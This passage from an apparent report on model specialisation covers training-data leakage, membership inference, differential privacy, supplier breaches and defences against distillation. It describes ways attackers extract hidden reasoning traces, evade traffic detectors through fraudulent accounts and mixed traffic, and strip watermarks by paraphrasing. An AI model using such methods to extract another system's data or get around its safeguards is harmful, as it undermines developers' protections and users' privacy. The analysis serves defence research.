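An attacker would also have trouble telling which generated texts came from the training data. The researchers could look up each text in a published training set. Someone who extracted 10,000 discharge notes from the hospital's model would have no training set to check, and many of the patients in the notes might not exist.

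### Leaks from private records

Researchers have extracted word-for-word training text, including contact details, from a closed commercial chat model using only prompts, according to *TRAP* (2026), a study of how models memorise private information. The study also cites evidence that fine-tuned models leak personal information at higher rates.

Fine-tuning doesn't always increase leakage, though. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after training on several sets of records. Supervised fine-tuning increased the leakage of every kind of personal detail on an artificial set, but reduced total leakage on a small set of pathology records. On the pathology records, the models produced fewer correct postcodes but more correct names.

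Some apparent leaks seem to be lucky guesses. Postcodes follow a fixed pattern, so a base model that has never seen the records will sometimes write a real one. Fine-tuning seems to have suppressed such guesses while teaching the model some of the actual names. Reporting only the total would have made this model look safer than it was. Further training on rated pairs of answers reduced the leakage of names in hospital discharge summaries.

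Larger models also reveal more of their training data, and text that appears more often is easier to extract, according to the research reviewed in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The paper also mentions an argument that some estimates are too high because the prompt contained clues. An attacker who has to type most of Mrs Hill's note to get the rest already knows a good deal about her.

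A model may also reproduce a record word for word but fail to answer a question about it. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites research in which word-for-word memorisation did not reliably predict whether a plain question would bring out the same information. The hospital's model might complete Mrs Hill's note from its opening words but give a wrong answer when someone asks why she was in hospital, so a hospital that tested only one kind of prompt could miss the leak.

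Removing names, addresses and identification numbers before training helps, but the same source reports that it doesn't necessarily stop leakage. For example, a note about the only 97-year-old in a village to have had a heart transplant identifies her even without her name. Having another model rewrite the notes doesn't make them private either, because an attacker may be able to detect which original notes went into the rewritten set.

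If customers can fine-tune a closed model themselves, they have another way to extract its data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public API and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles that came from its earlier training, not from the data they had just added. The experiment doesn't show that a company's private fine-tuning data could be extracted the same way, but a company that lets customers fine-tune its specialised model should probably test for it.

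### Membership inference

An attacker who already has a record, or a plausible guess at one, can try to find out whether the developer trained on it. This is called *membership inference*. One approach compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and its base give to the whole text x:

score(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

Suppose fine-tuning makes a typical new discharge note about 100 times more probable, because the model has learned the hospital's style, but makes the note about Mrs Hill a million times more probable. Then her note was very likely in the fine-tuning data. If the hospital trained only on notes from its addiction clinic, the attacker has also learned that Mrs Hill was a patient there. This comparison requires probabilities, so it is easier with open weights than through an API that returns only text.

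Average results can hide serious risks to individuals. *TRAP* describes an audit of medical imaging models in which the attack barely beat chance overall but identified some patients almost perfectly, especially those from under-represented groups. An attacker who is always right about 1 per cent of patients and guesses at random about the rest is right only 50.5 per cent of the time overall.

### Differential privacy

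*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D be the hospital's notes and D′ the same notes without Mrs Hill's. Training involves some randomness, so each set could produce many different models. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped, and for every other pair of data sets that differ in one record. The developer chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more protection. δ is a very small allowance for failure.

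Suppose that without Mrs Hill's note, the trained model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of correctly guessing why she was in hospital. With ε = 1 and δ small enough to ignore, including her note can raise this to at most 2.7 in 1,000. The same settings limit membership inference, so an attacker who thought her note equally likely to be in the data or not could become at most 73 per cent sure. With ε = 8, that limit rises to 99.97 per cent, which is practically no guarantee, although actual attacks may be much less successful.

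Developers usually get this guarantee by limiting how much each example can change the weights at each training step, then adding random noise to the total change. If a step uses 1,000 notes, with each note's effect capped at 1 unit and noise of about 1 unit, details found only in Mrs Hill's note can move the weights by about as much as the noise does. But if 900 of the notes list medication first, together they can move the weights by up to 900 units in the same direction, far more than the noise does. The developer calculates ε by adding up the privacy lost over all the steps.

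This is why differential privacy doesn't prevent imitation. The competitor wants what the notes have in common, and the guarantee is designed to let the model learn that. The guarantee also covers the copy, because nothing a competitor calculates from the model's answers can reveal more about Mrs Hill than the formula allows. A student can therefore draft notes as well as its teacher while her record stays private. This supports the claim in Yudkowsky's third premise that an imitator doesn't need the private data, at least for behaviour that many records share.

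The guarantee gets weaker when the same information appears in several records. If Mrs Hill has 30 notes and ε is 0.1 for each note, ε for all of them together is 3. Including all her notes could then multiply some probabilities by 20, compared with 1.1 for a single note. The hospital can define a record as everything about one patient, but it then has to add more noise for the same ε. A house rule that appears in hundreds of notes gets no useful protection under either definition.

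Differential privacy also conflicts with some specialisations. A law firm that wants its model to recall 100,000 confidential case outcomes, each from a single file, needs each file to strongly affect the answers about its case. A small ε rules this out. The firm would do better to keep the outcomes in a separate database and control who can search it.

### Contractors and suppliers

An outsider may find it easier to get the recipe from people than from the model. Experts who write examples or rate answers have to see the tasks and read the guidelines. A contractor for the property company with the boiler rule could find the rule in one sentence of the instructions, whereas an outsider asking the model random questions might need 30 million questions to find it. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may discourage contractors from sharing what they have seen, but neither prevents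 their employer from being careless with it.

In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, had managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that anyone with the link could open the files and edit some of them. Business Insider reviewed 85 documents, totalling thousands of pages, that contained instructions, training data and other project material. At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects.

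Google and OpenAI both moved away from Scale that year, but the reports link their decisions to a change in ownership. Meta was investing $14.3 billion in Scale and hiring its chief executive. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) reports that Google planned to leave after learning that Meta would own 49 per cent, although it had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) describes a concern that Meta could see its rivals' development work. Just after the deal, OpenAI's finance chief had signalled that OpenAI intended to keep working with Scale.

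Mercor, the supplier that worked with Harvey, had a more serious incident in March 2026. Hackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys from systems that installed it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a breach, and that a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of its data. Reports that the data included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed.

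According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the laboratories had most reason to worry that the breach had exposed how they select data, how they instruct people to label it, and how they train on it. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. A Meta spokesman later confirmed the pause to Bindley (2026) for *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, and Anthropic declined to comment. By then Mercor faced at least seven class actions over its contractors' personal data, which allegedly included recorded interviews and screenshots of their computers. Mercor strongly disputed the claims.

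In June, after an outside investigation, Mercor (2026) said that the effect on customers' information had been "very limited" because many customers worked on their own platforms. It also said that all the frontier laboratories had increased their work with it in recent months. Two weeks later, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had lost its business with Meta because of the breach. These claims are hard to reconcile, though Mercor may no longer have counted Meta among those laboratories. Mercor also has a strong interest in reassuring customers, and the laboratories have not published what they found.

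The breach did little visible damage to Mercor's prospects. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announced the investment, its chief executive, Foody (2026), presented working for both AI laboratories and ordinary companies as an advantage: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." A customer with a valuable recipe might worry about this, since general lessons from its project could help a competitor even if Mercor never disclosed its files.

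## Withholding, altering and marking answers

Tighter control of contractors protects a company's recipe and records, but a rival who only wants the model's behaviour can copy it from the answers. Yudkowsky allowed an exception for companies that keep their model's inputs and outputs away from customers. A hedge fund such as Bridgewater can do that completely, because it can earn money from its model's judgements without selling them. A company that sells answers has to expose something, but it can still choose its customers, monitor what they ask, leave out or change parts of the answers, and mark the rest so that it can recognise a copy of the model later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July 2026 that technology could solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

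### Limiting who may ask

According to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the quality of a copy depends partly on how many answers its makers can get. A company could therefore cap the number of questions per account, but this does little against an imitator with enough accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which an ordinary office worker might reach in a few months. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the imitators' questions with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it.

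A cap would also have to be very low to protect some specialisations. Sun and colleagues needed only 600 marks to copy much of GPT-5.4's grading, and a teacher who used the model to grade essays could easily need more than that in a term. A cap better protects a large set of independent facts, such as the law firm's 100,000 case outcomes, because the imitator has to ask about each one.

Checking who the customers are may help more. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that imitators had exploited most. But a company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users can't interview them all, and Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

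A company with a narrow product can guard against copying more easily. If it sells a lease reviewer to 200 property firms, it can verify every firm, accept only real leases and investigate when a firm suddenly sends ten times as many as usual. The access this leaves might well fall short of the "sufficiently wide-ranging access" that Yudkowsky's argument requires. However, these checks would not stop a customer from passing its own questions and the answers it received to one of the company's rivals.

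### Spotting suspicious traffic

A single question rarely reveals that someone is copying a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which many customers could have a good reason to send. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic also found accounts that shared payment methods and sent their questions at coordinated times.

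Such a pattern can take a while to become clear. OpenAI noticed the first signs of one campaign on 1 July 2026 and stopped it on 28 July, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). On 24 and 25 July, about 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts, about four each. No reasonable cap on prompts per user would have stopped them, and OpenAI could recognise the campaign only by looking at many accounts together. By the time it shut the campaign down, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

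Detectors also flag some honest customers, and because imitators are rare, these mistakes can make up a large share of the accounts flagged. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an imitator, and a detector flags 99 per cent of those accounts and 0.1 per cent of honest ones. Among a million accounts, it would flag 990 imitators and 999 honest customers. If a company banned every flagged account, about half of the bans would be mistaken.

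*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) benchmarks six imitation methods and ten defences. It compares the imitation methods using a Llama teacher with 70 billion weights and a Llama student with 8 billion, and tests the defences using a Qwen teacher with 72 billion and a Qwen student with 7 billion. The imitator had 1,000 questions in most of the tests and saw only the teacher's text.

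Three of the defences were traffic detectors, which learn what ordinary batches of questions look like and flag batches that differ. Two of the three recognised QEDKS, a method that starts with a few questions and expands them with templates and follow-ups. The detectors mostly failed to distinguish ordinary use from SeqKD, the simplest method, which is plain imitation using questions from an existing pool.

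The detectors saw only the questions. A company also has payment details, network addresses and timing, so it should be able to detect copying more reliably. The result still suggests that a private specialisation is hard to copy unnoticed, because the natural-looking questions that are hardest to detect seldom bring out an unusual house rule. An imitator who generates thousands of variations on unusual leases is more likely to find the rule, but is probably also easier to detect.

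### Hiding the reasoning

Companies that hide their models' reasoning traces assume that a student model learns less without them. OpenAI tested this assumption in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, working on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student on the teacher's exact traces and another on the summaries that customers see, then gave both light reinforcement learning. The table shows the students' results on two tests of computer security skill when they could reason at greatest length, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news article.

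| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The exact traces helped at every stage, but reinforcement learning helped more. A student trained on summaries and then with reinforcement learning beat a student trained only on the exact traces. The advantage of exact traces also depended on how long the students could reason. With a much smaller limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 per cent on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, and the one trained on exact traces scored 13.6.

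Anthropic reports a similar gap in programming. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) says that a student scored 80.4 per cent on a standard coding benchmark after training on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8, and 71.8 per cent after training on summaries. The student trained on summaries was therefore still fairly capable. Both companies have an interest in showing that traces are worth hiding, but the results agree with the earlier evidence that students can learn a great deal from traces.

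Imitators have found ways to make models reveal their hidden reasoning traces. OpenAI therefore had AI attackers try to extract this reasoning from its models. The attackers had only the information an outside user would have, and they adjusted their approach based on what they saw.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% |
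| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If every attempt had the same chance of success, an imitator who wanted 10,000 traces from earlier requests would need about 18,500 attempts against the older model and 5 million against the newer one, which would cost far more and be much easier to notice. OpenAI changed both the model and the defences, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. It also covers only the kinds of attack that OpenAI's attackers thought of.

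In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates from early evidence in actual use that new safeguards have cut the data imitators collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The company presumably can't count extraction it fails to recognise, so the true reduction could be smaller.

An imitator may not need the hidden traces. One alternative is trace inversion, in which another model writes plausible reasoning to fit the answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that researchers usually test defences too early, right after the student has trained on the teacher's output. A real imitator would continue with reinforcement learning, after which some defences that had looked effective fail. Their students, trained on data that is easy to get from current APIs, improved at reasoning as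 much as students trained on full hidden traces.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's experiment, where a gap of 8 to 10 points remained after light reinforcement learning. A longer run might have narrowed the gap. The tasks also differed, and exact traces may matter more for long security work. For now, hiding the trace looks like a good way to make imitation slower and more expensive, but not a reliable way to prevent it.

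It does even less for specialisations that show in the answer itself, such as Bridgewater's yes-or-no judgements about news articles.

### Changing the answers

A developer can also try to make its model's text useful to read but bad to train on. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by changing how the model picks each token. Normally, a teacher picks the next token x with a probability proportional to

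exp[log p_teacher(x) / τ]

where τ is the temperature. *Antidistillation sampling* adds a second term:

exp[log p_teacher(x) / τ + λ · Δ(x)]

Δ(x) estimates how much worse a student would become at some task by training on x, and λ sets the weight given to that estimate. The rule has the same form as the formula for fine-tuning on ratings, with Δ(x) in place of the rater's score.

The developer doesn't know which student an imitator will use, so it calculates Δ with a small stand-in called a *proxy*. Let w be the proxy's weights and g the gradient of its loss on the task, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A small training step on x moves the weights in the direction that makes x more probable, which is the gradient of log p_proxy(x). The step therefore changes the loss by an amount proportional to

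g · ∇log p_proxy(x)

It would be far too slow to work out a separate gradient for each of the tens of thousands of tokens the teacher might pick. But the same product also gives the rate at which log p_proxy(x) rises when the weights move in the direction g. The developer can therefore make two copies of the proxy in advance, one shifted slightly toward a higher loss and the other toward a lower loss, and compare their probabilities:

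Δ(x) = [log p(x; w + εg) − log p(x; w − εg)] / 2ε

Here ε is a small number. If the worsened copy assigns a token a higher probability than the improved copy does, training on that token will tend to make a student worse.

Suppose the teacher could continue a solution with "add" or "next", with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and that Δ is −1 for "add" and +1 for "next". With τ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the probabilities become about 36 and 64 per cent. A reader would hardly notice the difference. If a nonsensical token had a probability of 0.1 per cent and a Δ of +1, its probability would rise only to about 0.16 per cent, but a trace of several thousand tokens could still contain a few such tokens.

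Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight Qwen model as the teacher, a smaller Qwen as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. On a test of general knowledge, the teacher scored 72 per cent and the student reached up to 52 per cent after normal imitation. Antidistillation sampling cut the student's score to as little as 40 per cent and lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 4 per cent. Raising the temperature until the teacher's accuracy fell by the same amount left the student at about 52 per cent. The method worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families, which matters because a developer will rarely guess the student's family correctly.

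A larger λ protects the model more but makes its answers worse for everyone. In a talk also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, a co-author described a setting at which the teacher still scored 80 per cent while the student fell from 62 to about 45. Most of the traces looked reasonable, but one about schoolchildren's money contained fragments of computer code, which might puzzle a paying customer. The speaker was sure that someone could write filters to get round the method.

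In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) avoid such fragments by having a second model rewrite each trace before the customer sees it. The rewritten trace has to make sense and lead to the correct answer. They had a language model propose several instructions for the rewriter, trained proxy students on the rewritten traces, and had the model propose new instructions based on which had harmed the students most. The best instruction cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent, to below 20 per cent on two mathematics benchmarks. Stronger students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they learned the faulty reasoning better.

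The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 per cent on one benchmark and 22 per cent on the other. These gains are less impressive than they sound because the rewriter, a model with about 120 billion weights, was correcting the mistakes of a 7-billion-weight teacher. A company protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting, and would also have to pay for a second model to process every trace.

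Both methods did less well in the October benchmark. Antidistillation sampling hurt students trained with QEDKS but had little effect on those trained with SeqKD or with SODA, which trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. Results were also mixed for a third defence, DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer to make its text harder to learn from. Trace rewriting had a more consistent but modest effect. Liu and colleagues' questions ranged from ordinary chat to science and common sense, so there may have been less step-by-step reasoning to disrupt than in Ma and colleagues' mathematics problems.

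The benchmark measured public skills that the student's base model had partly learned already. For a private specialisation, changing the answers has a more basic limitation, because the customer needs the specialised output. If a model reviews leases and recommends sending those with a certain boiler to an engineer, its answers must include that recommendation to be useful. The company can obscure the reasoning behind the recommendation, but an imitator can still train on the recommendation itself.

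### Marking the answers

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in a model's text. It doesn't prevent copying, but it may let the developer recognise a student that trained on the text. In a simple version, the developer secretly selects half of all tokens and makes the teacher slightly more likely to use them. Ordinary text contains about 50 per cent selected tokens, and the marked text might contain 60. If n tokens include G selected ones, the developer calculates

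z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

which is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the expected number. With 600 selected tokens out of 1,000, z is 6.3, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion times if the tokens were independent.

The pattern can persist in a student because imitation moves the student's probabilities toward those that produced the answers, including the preference for the selected tokens. The student usually learns a weaker version. If 52 per cent of its tokens are selected ones, a sample of 1,000 gives a z of only 1.3, which could easily be chance, but a sample of 100,000 gives 12.6. The owner therefore needs a lot of the student's text, and also needs to test unrelated models, since some may happen to favour the selected tokens. An imitator who mixes one teacher's answers with nine times as much unmarked text will weaken the pattern further.

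Ma and colleagues compared several kinds of mark. They trained three student models on marked solutions to school mathematics problems, then asked each one 20 questions per test. The teacher model scored 88.8 per cent without any mark.

| Kind of mark | Teacher's accuracy | Tests that detected a marked student | Tests that wrongly flagged an unmarked student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 88.8% | 100% | 99–100% |
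| A secret wave pattern in the probabilities (GINSEW) | 69.0% | 4–8% | 7–16% |
| Favouring a selected set of tokens | 71.2% | 0–88% | 0–1% |
| Inserting messages into the text | 88.8% | 52–100% | 0–2% |
| A secret trigger added by rewriting | 91.0% | 99–100% | 0–2% |

The synonym test caught every marked student only because it flagged nearly every student. The two marks based on probabilities made the teacher much worse and often disappeared in training. In Ma and colleagues' own method, shown in the last row, the rewriter links a secret trigger to a certain response in a tenth of the traces. The owner later checks whether a suspected student gives that response to the trigger. The link survived three attempts to remove it, all of which made the student worse at mathematics.

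Liu and colleagues tested three other marking methods or versions of them, and none worked consistently. One often left no detectable signal in the students. GINSEW's signal was clearest in students trained with QEDKS, and Radioactivity sometimes gave marked students lower scores than unmarked ones. They also tried using no mark and only comparing how the teacher and a suspected student answer a set of test questions, but this did not reliably rank copies above unrelated models.

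Rewording the answers before training weakened the Radioactivity mark but also made the student less accurate. Paraphrasing lowered the student's average accuracy from 58.1 to 56.1 per cent, and translating the answers into French and back lowered it to 48.6 per cent. Both methods made the student's answers much less like the teacher's. A competitor that only wanted a capable student might accept the two-point loss from paraphrasing.

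Even a reliable mark helps only if the owner can question the suspected model, which is impossible if a rival uses the copy only internally. A mark can also reach a student by accident. People post chatbots' answers online, as they did on ShareGPT, and another developer could collect them without questioning the model. A positive test would then show that some of the student's training text came from the marked model, but not who had copied it or how.

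### Costs to honest users

The blogger O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for reasoning traces and need them to check what a model is doing when it works on its own. He accepts that traces are not always reliable, but thinks they are often the first sign that something has gone wrong. For example, if a model tidying a company's files misunderstands which folder is the backup, someone reading the full trace might notice before the model deletes anything, but a summary could leave the mistake out.

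The defences also cause technical problems. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's newer models discard their previous reasoning if a customer's program changes earlier parts of the conversation, for instance by shortening them to save money. The model must then redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends that programs only add to a conversation, and offers its own tool for shortening one.

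Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. A company that sends 100,000 requests a day could still have nearly 100 wrongly blocked. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that customers may have to pay for these requests even though they get no answer. Charging makes sense as a deterrent, because imitators could otherwise keep trying for free, but it means honest customers are charged as well as inconvenienced. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's November report gives no rate for wrongly blocked requests, so it is hard to judge how much OpenAI inconvenienced its users to achieve the fall from 54.0 to 0.2 per cent.

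Customers know when a request has been blocked, but in June 2026 Anthropic announced hidden safeguards for people it suspected of using Claude Fable 5 to develop competing models. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that they would make the model less effective without switching the user to another one. Anthropic's measures against copying the model through its answers were visible. The company expected the hidden safeguards to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. A student wrongly suspected of building a rival model could still spend weeks on bad advice and have no reason to complain, because language models sometimes give bad advice anyway.

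许 reports that Anthropic has also given up meaningful revenue by refusing imitators' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. Imitators are paying customers, so a developer that does nothing earns more in the short term and avoids annoying anyone else. Anthropic wants other developers and resellers to adopt similar defences, because an imitator who finds Claude too hard to copy can question a less protected model instead.

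## What imitation does to competition between developers

A determined imitator can eventually get past most of these defences, so their main commercial value is in delaying imitation. The value of that delay depends on how much the specialisation cost, how much it earns and how long it would have stayed useful anyway.

### How long a lead has to last

Suppose a company spends $50 million specialising a model for insurance claims. After running costs, the model earns $10 million a month until a rival brings out a copy, and nothing after that. If the copy arrives after T months, the company's profit in millions of dollars is

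10T − 50

The company loses $20 million if a copy appears after 3 months, breaks even if it appears after 5 months, and gains $70 million if it appears after 12 months.

The assumption that income falls to nothing is pessimistic. Some customers will stay because they have built the original into their own software, or because the copy mishandles claims that the original gets right. But a better general model may make both the original and the copy obsolete at once. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

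| Assumption | Copy after 3 months | Copy after 12 months | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income stops when the copy arrives | −$20 million | +$70 million | 5 months |
| The company keeps 40% of its income after the copy, and the product sells for 12 months in all | +$16 million | +$70 million | about 10 days |
| Income stops when the copy arrives, and a general model replaces both after 6 months | −$20 million | +$10 million | 5 months |
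| The same, but after 4 months | −$20 million | −$10 million | none |

Keeping 40 per cent of the income protects the company better than several months of extra delay would. In the last row, the company would lose money even if nobody copied it.

The imitator also has to make a profit. Suppose that each company earns $4 million a month once the copy is on sale, and that the product again sells for a total of 12 months. An imitator who finishes after 3 months earns $36 million, while one who needs 9 months earns only $12 million. If copying costs $15 million, it is profitable only if it takes less than about 8 months. A defence that only slows imitators down can therefore deter them from starting. But if copying costs almost nothing, several rivals will do it and undercut one another until nobody earns much, which is close to the assumption in the first row.

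New base models can also help the owner. Suppose the company spent $40 million of the original $50 million on private data, which it can reuse, and $10 million on training. A better base model comes out every 6 months, and customers then want only products built on the newest one. The rival has to question each new version to copy it. If copying takes 3 months each time, the company loses $20 million on the first version and makes $20 million on each later one, so it is in overall profit from the third version onward.

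### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

Nobody has published figures like these for a real case of copying. American developers have published some details of the copying they believe they detected, starting with the three campaigns against Claude in February 2026, which Anthropic blamed on three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
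|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | Reasoning on varied tasks, grades for other models' answers, politically safe versions of sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about 21% | Reasoning and tool use on long tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 79% | Coding on long tasks, using and coordinating tools |

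DeepSeek's small share is surprising, because its R1 model had caused the most alarm in Washington. But a few well-chosen exchanges can be valuable. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics so that Claude could serve as a reward model. Sun and colleagues showed that a small number of grades is enough to copy much of a model's judgement.

Not everything in the table is an attempt to copy a specialisation. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the rewritten political questions in order to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Anthropic had not specialised Claude in Chinese censorship, so DeepSeek was using Claude much as a company might use a contractor.

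Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An imitator this quick can start collecting a new model's answers almost immediately, although it still has to collect enough of them and train on them.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions. It matched details of the requests to particular DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of the third campaign with MiniMax's published plans. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the matches.

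OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed on 30 September 2026 and concerns the July campaign, in which users tried to extract the models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI blamed a "core cluster" of the activity on people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons".

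The July campaign can't have contributed much to Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that Harvey and Cognition later built on. Moonshot released K3 in mid-July, more than a week before the two days in which OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts. If Moonshot was behind them, it was probably collecting material for another model.

### The American advisory and China's replies

Earlier in September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI had made a much broader accusation in a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

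The agencies also claimed that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, and that it saves them much time and money. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also listed the skills DeepSeek had sought, including legal work, answering questions, and creative and professional writing. If the list is right, DeepSeek wanted specialised skills as well as general reasoning. The agencies did not say how much it collected for each skill or how well its models then performed.

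China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common technique, accused the United States of double standards, and promised countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry dismissed the US advisory on distillation as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

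The commerce ministry had taken a similar position in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 to build K3. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes in its note on the ministry's statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. It is hard to see how both could be true, unless the ministry was denying only something larger or less legitimate than ordinary distillation.

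The ministry is right that American companies also train on Chinese models' output. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early fine-tuning data for its Inkling model. This example supports the ministry's claim that the technique is ordinary, but the American complaint is about permission. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

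Moonshot employee Randy Xian answered the accusation about K3 with a joke. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him as saying that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a leading model in 15 days.

This is a good reply to the claim that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable, because nobody could train a base model with 2.8 trillion weights in two weeks. It is a weaker reply to the claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers in the last rounds of fine-tuning, because a well-equipped company could do that in two weeks. Anthropic had also announced safeguards for Fable 5 in June, so some outsiders may have been able to question it before the date Xian gave.

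### The dates in the advisory

A developer can't train on answers from a model that doesn't exist yet. The agencies say which American models each company copied and, in several cases, which of its own models it trained on their answers, so readers can check the order of events. The table uses the month of each model's first public release.

| Model that the agencies say benefited | First released | Named sources already public | Named sources released later |
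|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Gemini 2.5 previews (March and April), Claude Sonnet 4 (May), Grok 4 (July), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | GPT-4o | none |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | none |

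The table leaves out a few sources whose names are too vague to date, such as "GPT-4 Mini" and "Claude Opus". The entries for Moonshot are possible, but most of those for R1 are not. The NSA, CISA and FBI themselves date R1 to early 2025, and say that DeepSeek collected this material for R1 and an earlier model, V3, between late 2024 and mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, at the end of September 2025.

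Some of this may have an innocent explanation. DeepSeek kept updating R1 and V3 during 2025, and the agencies may have used those names for every version. For example, DeepSeek could have trained the May 2025 update of R1 on answers from Claude 3.7. Similarly, MiniMax might have used Gemini 3 Pro for a successor to M2.

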